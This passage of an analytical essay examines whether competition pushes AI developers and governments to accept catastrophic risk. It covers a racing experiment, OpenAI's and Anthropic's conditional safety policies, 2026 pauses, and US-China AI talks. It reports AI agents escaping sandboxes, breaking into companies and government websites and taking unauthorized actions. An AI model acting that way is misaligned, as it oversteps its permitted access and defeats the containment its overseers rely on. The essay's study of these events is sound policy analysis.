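A player's risk of a setback rose in proportion to how often they chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. A player in the 60 per cent group who chose Unsafe half the time therefore faced a 30 per cent risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer the setback.

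The results did not support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

The clearest other pattern the two researchers found was that players responded to their opponent's last move. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round by about 1.8. Players who began with an Unsafe choice also tended to choose Unsafe more often later. This resembles the ratchet that Armstrong and colleagues described.

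The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but that result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When the leading player had just chosen Unsafe, a larger lead instead went with slightly higher odds of choosing Unsafe again. The researchers had not predicted any of these patterns, so the patterns need to be tested in a new experiment before policymakers rely on them.

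The rules may help explain why players who were behind took risks. A loser never suffers the setback, so a player who is behind and chooses Unsafe can suffer it only if that choice closes the gap. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which has a similar effect.

The experiment also leaves out the risk externality, because an unsafe player endangers only their own winnings. Many participants chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent, although people might be expected to take more care with a danger that falls entirely on themselves than with one they share with others. An experiment testing Bostrom's Type-2a incentive would have to let one player's unsafe victory wipe out both players' money. It would also help to let the pairs make agreements and to vary whether each player could see if the other was keeping them.

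## What AI developers have done under competition

AI companies have far more at stake than the players in a game or an experiment, so their conduct is better evidence of what competition does. The clearest support for the argument about racing would be a company that knew its AI system had an unresolved alignment problem but released it, or used it internally, because of a rival's progress. This standard excludes companies that carelessly missed a fault and companies that merely rushed out a safe system to beat a competitor.

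As of December 2026, no developer appears to have admitted deploying unverified AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Several have safety policies that address competition, and two of them have also delayed their work, which put them at some disadvantage.

### Three reasons to hurry

A company might hurry because it wants revenue, because it wants a decisive strategic advantage, or because it fears that a less careful rival will get there first. These motives should lead to somewhat different behavior. A company seeking revenue has reason to release products. A company seeking a decisive strategic advantage could gain more by keeping its best system to itself and using it for research. A company that mainly feared a less careful rival should be glad to slow down if the rival did too.

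The companies publicly deny the second motive. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* calls for a balance of power in which "no single actor, or small set of actors, can dominate the rest". According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post on September 14, 2026 that AI could go very badly if people lost control of the future to it, or if power ended up with a single person or company.

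Even if such statements are sincere, they don't remove the incentive to launch early. A company that doesn't want to dominate may still fear that a rival will. In the launch-threshold formula, that fear lowers *L*, the value to the company of a rival's safe success, and so raises the risk the company will accept.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards they require. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might "adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall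 risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, but the clause is narrower than the argument about racing because it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system. A developer that kept to the clause could not use it to justify launching early in anticipation of a rival's launch.

The condition about overall risk is easier to meet for misuse than for loss of control. If criminals can already plan an attack with a rival's model, a second model of similar ability may add little danger. But each system that could escape control is a separate danger, so a second one adds to the total risk.

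OpenAI also said it was building more automated tests because it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Experts would still carry out "deep dives". The company was fitting its testing to the speed of development, which is a mild form of the pressure that race models describe. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, adds that only the framework's cyber category triggered safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to capabilities at the highest level, "Critical". In 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements, but said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

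Anthropic changed its policy more sharply. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 paired each level of capability with safeguards meant to keep the risk acceptable, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped this pledge.

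Anthropic's explanation was largely about its rivals. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that the company saw little sense in "unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in *Anthropic drops safety pledge*, 2026). Firstpost reports that the company also cited the lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that earlier versions warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word.

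Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave up the pledge because it thought such a race was likely, though it says this situation "has not yet arisen".

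The new policy contains promises that depend on where competitors stand. The last row below is a situation that Anthropic does not list.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
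| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind | No specific promise to delay |

A developer with a careless competitor close behind has the strongest incentive to launch early. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in situations it has not listed, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit (Anthropic, 2026). But a company has that freedom without a policy, and the old pledge was meant to make pausing harder to avoid.

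The first two promises also apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. The baseline for the doubling is the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research.

Anthropic may be getting close to meeting the second condition. In autumn 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Associated Press, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). METR's researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the increase. The estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has met the condition, because it covers only one kind of task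 and measures from a different starting point than Anthropic's policy does.

In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the framework's safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Making restraint conditional can be reasonable, because a promise to match a rival's caution gives the rival a reason to be cautious. Fermi and Rabi wanted to do the same with the hydrogen bomb, and they thought the United States could very probably detect a rival's test. Anthropic, by contrast, concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and OpenAI says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. If companies can't see one another's precautions, each may assume that the others' are weak and relax its own.

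### Launches under pressure

The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is one of the stronger possible examples of a rushed deployment. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into the startup Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the startup's servers. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the company's largest planned training run restarted on August 28. OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, about six weeks after the Hugging Face announcement.

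*Path to Astra* classes Astra as OpenAI's first model with Critical cyber capabilities, and OpenAI restricted its launch. It first gave access to a limited set of organizations, and the version for the general public refuses advanced cyber requests. These measures make it harder for customers to misuse Astra, but they protect much less against a model that pursues the wrong goals, particularly one used inside OpenAI.

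On November 30, Altman wrote that the immediate limits on progress would be "around monitorability and alignment", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. His remark suggests that OpenAI considered neither problem solved when it launched Astra three months earlier, though it doesn't show that OpenAI knew of a specific fault and ignored it.

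OpenAI doesn't appear to have given a rival's progress as its reason for launching Astra, and sales are enough to explain the launch. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that customers used Astra so heavily that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save computing power for existing ones. Competition for those customers may have affected the timing, but that would be a race for revenue rather than for decisive strategic advantage.

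Anthropic also had difficulty judging whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Its policy at the time required a detailed case about misalignment for any model that did. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous version.

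Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. The timing fits the idea that companies loosen their rules as those rules begin to constrain them. It also fits Anthropic's explanation that lists of required controls had proved too rigid and that developers should instead have to argue that their systems are safe. The new standard could be stricter than the old one if independent reviewers enforced it. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt it, but will not commit to following it alone.

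Nearly all the large American developers had accidents in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several besides the attack on Hugging Face:

- Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced in July that Claude had broken into three organizations.
- Meta's Muse broke into another company in August. Meta blamed a testing firm's misconfiguration, which had given the model access to the internet.
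- Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, during a test of its cyber capabilities.

Competition may not explain all of this, because containing a skilled hacking system is hard, and a company with no competitors might also have made a mistake in setting up a test. Google's case is more informative about the conditions for restraint. The company disclosed the break-ins four months late and after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, so its rivals could not have used them to judge how careful it was.

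### Pauses and delays

The same companies have also held back. These are the main cases from the second half of 2026:

| Month | Developer | What it held back | What prompted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Frontier training | A model's escape from its sandbox |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A series of security breaches |
| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorized behavior |
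| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, and the general release of new frontier models | No specific incident, according to Anthropic |

One of the breaches behind OpenAI's September pause involved an agent that was supposed to be practising searches. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that the agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Other agents gained unauthorized access to government websites. OpenAI later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". At the end of November, outsiders still could not tell whether the pause had ended.

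OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest counterexample to the argument about racing. OpenAI had planned to release the more capable model in October but held it back because of how it behaved. According to KTVU, the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorized behavior. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason, because few businesses want to buy an agent that takes unauthorized actions. The decision concerned public release, so OpenAI could still have used such a model for its own research, which is the use that matters most if AI speeds up AI development.

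OpenAI's rivals did not stop when it did. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic kept releasing new models in the autumn, including updates to its most advanced lines, Mythos and Fable. In Gan's model, the other laboratories also keep racing when one holds back.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said the company would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic is also holding back the general release of some frontier models until it gets better at detecting and preventing misuse.

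Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between about a ninth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese one. The delay will probably set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, since Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research will continue in the meantime. Some of the work will also help whenever training starts. Anthropic is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

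Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence of restraint than OpenAI's pauses. A company whose agents have just broken into government websites might stop only because it is worried about regulators, lawsuits and customers. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted Anthropic's decision. Still, the public had seen months of alarming news about AI, and Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks.

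Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence of investors' views, because prices can move for many reasons, but it does not support the idea that investors always punish caution.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained, more capable model to do research on future models, though safety researchers can use the model as soon as Anthropic approves it for internal use. Anthropic's 24-hour check of Claude Mythos Preview had missed the most concerning behaviors. Two weeks would give testers more time to find rare faults before the model helps build its successor.

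Amodei would like the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. The comparison isn't exact, since the legal rule would apply only to large jumps in capability and Anthropic's applies to each improved model. But the gap is roughly what one would expect of a company that wants more caution than it thinks it can manage alone.

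In Tan's model, players deploy regardless of how bad a catastrophe would be. The model describes the last stage of a race, when holding back has no effect on the danger. All of these delays are hard to reconcile with it, but companies that stop for weeks at a time presumably don't believe that a rival is about to win for good. Their restraint in 2026 is therefore only limited evidence of what they would do if they did believe it.

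### What the executives want from one another

On September 11, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival labs. Siddiqui links this to warnings from former researchers, resignations and the news about agents escaping their sandboxes, and notes that agreement with competitors might be difficult. OpenAI's *Our principles* had already anticipated periods when the company would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious alignment problems "before proceeding further with our work".

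Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment.

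Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that neither company has fully kept this commitment. He credits both with letting evaluators in, but says they have stopped short of employee-like access because they want to protect their intellectual property. A rival could learn a lot from an evaluator who had full access and disclosed what they saw, so competition is limiting access even though both companies apparently want to be more open.

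Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) called for laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and control the pace of the frontier. Amodei still considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that companies could build it safely.

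Only the first of these reasons depends on a rival. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included everyone, and presumes that he would not. This matters for Bostrom's coordination test because if Amodei would continue even if all his rivals agreed to stop, competition is not what keeps him building AI, and any disaster caused by a mistaken belief that it was safe would be closer to Type-0. Amodei's support for binding limits on speed suggests that competition does affect how fast he builds it.

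A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, which would loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They wrote that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind, and they rejected the idea of a race with one company as "the sole winner".

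OpenAI favors using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. It has promised to publish its progress on perplexity over time, although the figures are commercially sensitive. According to Webtekno, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains a model makes by reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI also calculates its figures from its own private code, so outsiders can't check them, and a promise to stop at a threshold won't reassure rivals who can't tell how close OpenAI is to it.

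Altman and Brockman proposed no way to enforce their limits, while Amodei wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of an unsafe model. Both positions fit a company that fears less careful rivals, but Amodei's fits better because the rule he wants could stop his own company. His proposed speed limits would also fall most heavily on the leading companies, which partly answers the cynical objection that such companies often welcome regulation because it burdens smaller competitors more.

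### Can competition make AI safer?

Competition may also give companies a reason to spend more on safety. Customers avoid products that harm them, and a company with a reputation for care can win business from a reckless one. Amodei calls his version of this idea the "Race to the Top", by which he means adopting good practices and letting competition spread them. This is different from hurrying to build a safe AI before someone else builds an unsafe one.

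Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says once a few recruits have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Other companies can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

This is plausible, though Amodei has an obvious interest in believing it and gives no figures. Mowshowitz points out that applicants may exaggerate how much they care about a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic. He also thinks that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one to be safer and one to reach superintelligence. The first doesn't make up for the second if even the safest company falls well short of what superintelligence will require. Amodei admits part of this, namely that the Race to the Top works best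 for the company in the lead and that leading speeds up the whole field.

The effect also depends on who bears the harm, as Nielsen argues about markets in general. In an invented example, a fault has a 20 per cent chance of costing a company 50 in lost sales and a 1 per cent chance of doing 100,000 of damage to everyone else. The possible lost sales give the company a reason to spend up to 10 on a repair. Counting the harm to everyone else, the repair would be worth up to 1,010. Competition for customers would therefore get the company to make a repair costing less than 10 but not a more expensive one, and it is the expensive repairs that take long enough for a company to lose its lead.

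Market pressure can improve security because a company's model weights are its most valuable property, which gives it a reason to protect them from theft. Market pressure is least effective at correcting rare faults in systems that a company uses only for its own research, because there are no customers to notice them.

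## What governments have done under competition

Governments can require AI companies to look for faults that customers would never notice, but they may hesitate if a foreign rival could use the delay to pull ahead. A government that expected the first country with superintelligence to dominate the others would probably hurry its own developers, demand little testing, keep its best systems secret and deny its rivals chips. The American government has done some of these things, and the Chinese government has done fewer in public, though outsiders know little about what it does in secret.

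### Talk of winning in Washington

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite this as a sign that many Americans think a race has begun. But the commission can only advise Congress, and the American AI industry of 2026 looks little like the Manhattan Project, because private companies compete to build the leading models and sell access to them.

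President Trump describes AI as a contest that one country will win. In September 2026, shortly after Amodei proposed pacing frontier AI development, Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States would keep its lead over China. When he met President Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

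Slogans about winning are weak evidence of what a president believes, especially a few weeks before midterm elections. Suppose that 90 per cent of leaders who believed in decisive strategic advantage would use such slogans, and so would 80 per cent of those who didn't. Someone who began with even odds that Trump believed in it should then raise the estimate only to 53 per cent.

Trump's remark about guardrails is more informative, because he gave the American lead as a reason for doing without precautions. He may have other reasons too. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at a summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. If his only objection to rules were that China would catch up, international rules should appeal to him, because they could bind China as well. He may doubt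 that China would obey them, or he may simply dislike regulation. He also called the technology "almost completely good". A government that sees so little danger would have no reason to insist on tests even without a rival, and a resulting disaster would be closer to Bostrom's Type-0.

Competition has been an official reason for loosening at least one demand on AI developers. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety-test results with the government. This was a modest form of verification, since developers had to report their results but did not have to pass any test. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and days later made American dominance in AI the stated aim of federal policy. Rendall and his co-authors quote the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race.

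Other cuts had little to do with China. In early 2025, the government's cost-cutting drive targeted all employees still on probation. According to Rendall and colleagues, it dismissed most of the federal staff who worked on AI, including some who worked on safety. A government trying to win a technological race would be unlikely to fire its own experts.

The government has since encouraged some voluntary testing, including through a June 2026 executive order on tests before release. On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord has no penalties, so a company could fail an audit and launch anyway. It also sets no limit on speed, so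 Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race.

Some members of Congress want much stricter rules on AI than the president does. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The president, however, controls the agencies that would have to enforce any rule.

### Selling chips to a rival

Export decisions are better evidence of what officials believe than speeches are, because they cost somebody money. The United States licenses sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* describes as the most advanced processor Chinese buyers can get with approved licenses. Officials who were sure that the first superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world would be unlikely to let a rival buy the hardware to build one. Rendall and colleagues take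 the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that the American government has not consistently raced.

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. Exporters now need licenses to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a report from the news aggregator Head Topics.

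The same report says that Trump had put off tougher limits and did not want to insult China just before his visit. He also suggested that Nvidia could sell its newer Blackwell chips there in two or three years, when they were no longer the most advanced. That delay would cover most of 2027 and 2028, the years that the AI Futures Project considers crucial. But Trump probably did not expect those years to decide who ruled the world, since he was worried about insulting China.

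US officials disagree with one another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was frustrated that the Commerce Department was taking so long to restrict certain Nvidia chips. American policy may therefore come from a struggle between people who believe in decisive advantage and people who don't, rather than from a single shared belief.

Chip sales also bring in revenue and may keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. Those benefits could justify the sales if a government expects the competition to last for decades, but not if it expects a decisive victory within three years.

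### Is China racing?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they think China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first.

Official policy gives them some support. China has wanted to lead the world in AI since at least 2017, when its government set the goal of becoming a major center of AI innovation by 2030. But its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mostly aims to spread the technology through industry, public services and daily life. It targets more than 70 per cent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the competition between countries would have less reason to make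 adoption its main target.

The Chinese state also invests directly. A national AI fund set up in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan, or a little over $8 billion. Local governments and private companies spend much more, so the fund's size is a poor guide to total spending. One also can't tell from a budget whether the money is for factories, chatbots or superintelligence.

Chinese officials talk mainly about cooperation. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, says that cooperation should come first and competition should have limits. It accuses the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation while restricting exports. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi wants the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under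 human control.

A government that was secretly racing could easily call for restraint. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its secret biological weapons program. The country that is behind gains whenever the leader slows down, so China has a reason to recommend restraint whatever its own plans are.

Chinese chip purchases are more informative. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s while they try to build their own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. Declining good chips makes more sense for a government that wants long-run self-sufficiency than for one racing to superintelligence, which should want every good chip it can buy. However, Bessent has an interest in making American export policy look harmless, and some Chinese companies have been renting better chips abroad.

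Some evidence points the other way. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. This is a race for military advantage, though a faster command system is far from superintelligence. Rendall and his co-authors themselves cite a 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

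Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than their government. Xiao Lei, the board secretary of the AI company Zhipu, expects Chinese models to break through within 24 months and perhaps overtake foreign ones, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】智譜(02513):中國大模型相對美國機會更多，於未來兩年突圍* (2026). Zhipu is publicly traded, so he was speaking partly to investors. He also expects Chinese developers to keep publishing open models to gain influence. This would be an odd way to pursue a decisive strategic advantage, because a rival can download an open model the day it appears.

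The claim that China is not racing is therefore plausible as a description of its public conduct, but much less certain for classified programs. It could also quickly stop being true, since Chinese companies already have skilled researchers and large data centers, and the government could take control of them if it decided to race.

### Who promotes the story of a race

Rendall and colleagues quote a chapter called "The most dangerous fiction", in which the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and three co-authors also wrote *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), about technology companies and investors as power brokers in the supposed race.

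Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Rendall and his co-authors compare it with earlier cases in which groups exaggerated foreign threats because they had privileged information and stood to gain from competitive policies. They quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". If officials accept that view, companies like his can expect lighter regulation and more government help. In RAND's exercises, players who heard of a large Chinese AGI project often recommended such help.

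The companies' claims can be true even if the companies benefit from making them, and their interests differ. Nvidia makes money by selling chips to China, while a company that trains models benefits if its Chinese competitors can't get those chips. Some executives may also believe what they say. Their lobbying is a reason to give their claims about China less weight, but it is not evidence that China isn't making progress.

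An exaggerated threat could lead a government to accept more risk. In the friendlier race from the launch-threshold example, the rival had a 20 per cent chance of launching first and the developer would accept a 12.8 per cent risk of catastrophe. If lobbyists persuaded the developer that the rival's chance was 50 per cent, it would accept a 24.5 per cent risk. Rendall and colleagues fear that China might then start racing too, which would make the lobbyists' estimate look accurate.

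### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments began to talk about AI accidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on September 20 but kept export controls out of the discussion. Later that week Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about risks and benefits. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

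The US-China agreement on a communication channel for AI incidents left out most of the details. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House's announcement, notes that the agreement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

A channel between the American and Chinese governments could prevent a war caused by mistaking an AI accident for an attack. If an American company's agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power grid, the Chinese government might think the attack was deliberate. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The scenario is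 plausible because OpenAI's agents have already hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

The planned US-China AI incident channel would do little to delay a dangerous launch, because governments would use it after something had gone wrong. It might still help indirectly. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home. Google took four months to disclose that Gemini had broken into three companies. A legal duty to report would give regulators, and perhaps rivals, earlier evidence of how careful each developer was.

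Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in UTS's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that a developer that discloses a failure helps everyone else but bears the consequences itself, and may show attackers where it is weak. A report from one government to another would also reveal something about what the sender's most advanced systems can do. Each government therefore has a reason to define "incident" narrowly.

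Chinese negotiators apparently wanted to settle these questions in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a Chinese state-media account, lists three possible subjects:

- how to classify and grade risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control
- which incidents each country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't
- how to give China a full part in discussions of AI and let more countries be heard

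Bessent described a slightly different agenda on November 10, saying he expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release. This is closer to verification than the incident channel is, but exchanging practices does not commit either side to using them.

### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge to cooperate more on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

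It is unclear whether the separate dialogue between officials took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, said both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. On November 24, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Neither government appears to have published results from such a meeting by early December.

The most specific result of the leaders' meeting was about military AI, and only the American side described it. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first phrase covers every decision and the second only large operations, so it is unclear how much he thought they had agreed. According to VOA, the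 understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Main business for November | Sharing methods of testing models before release | Grading risks and reporting incidents |
| Military AI | Humans take part in military decisions | AI stays under human control, with no specific military limits |
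| Chip controls | Separate from the talks | Inconsistent with the call for cooperation |

The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, notes that Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to leave decisions about using nuclear weapons to humans. It adds that American officials have not explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. The agreement could reduce the danger of an accidental war, but it does not address whether a company may release an unverified system or use one in its own research.

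American confidence may have made these talks easier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's belief in an American lead gives him more leeway to approve discussions, though he considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. By that reasoning, a narrowing gap would make cooperation harder while also leaving less time for testing.

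### Sharing safety methods

Rendall and his co-authors propose a form of cooperation that doesn't require either side to slow down. No country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods of aligning AI. Similarly, during the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and his co-authors also point out that alignment research can reverse the unilateralist's curse, because if one country finds a method that works and shares it, the others will probably adopt it.

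In the bitter race from the launch-threshold example, sharing safety methods could make a rival's victory much less dangerous, but it would do little to stop the developer from gambling. If shared methods cut the risk of the rival's system causing a catastrophe from 30 to 10 per cent, the total risk when the developer waits would fall from 17.5 to 7.5 per cent. The developer's launch threshold would fall only from 45.5 to 43.5 per cent, because the developer would still badly want to win.

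Governments might refuse to share AI safety methods, because a method that makes an AI system easier to control can also make it more useful to an army or a business. VOA reports that Trump does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China, so his officials would have to decide which safety methods were part of that lead.
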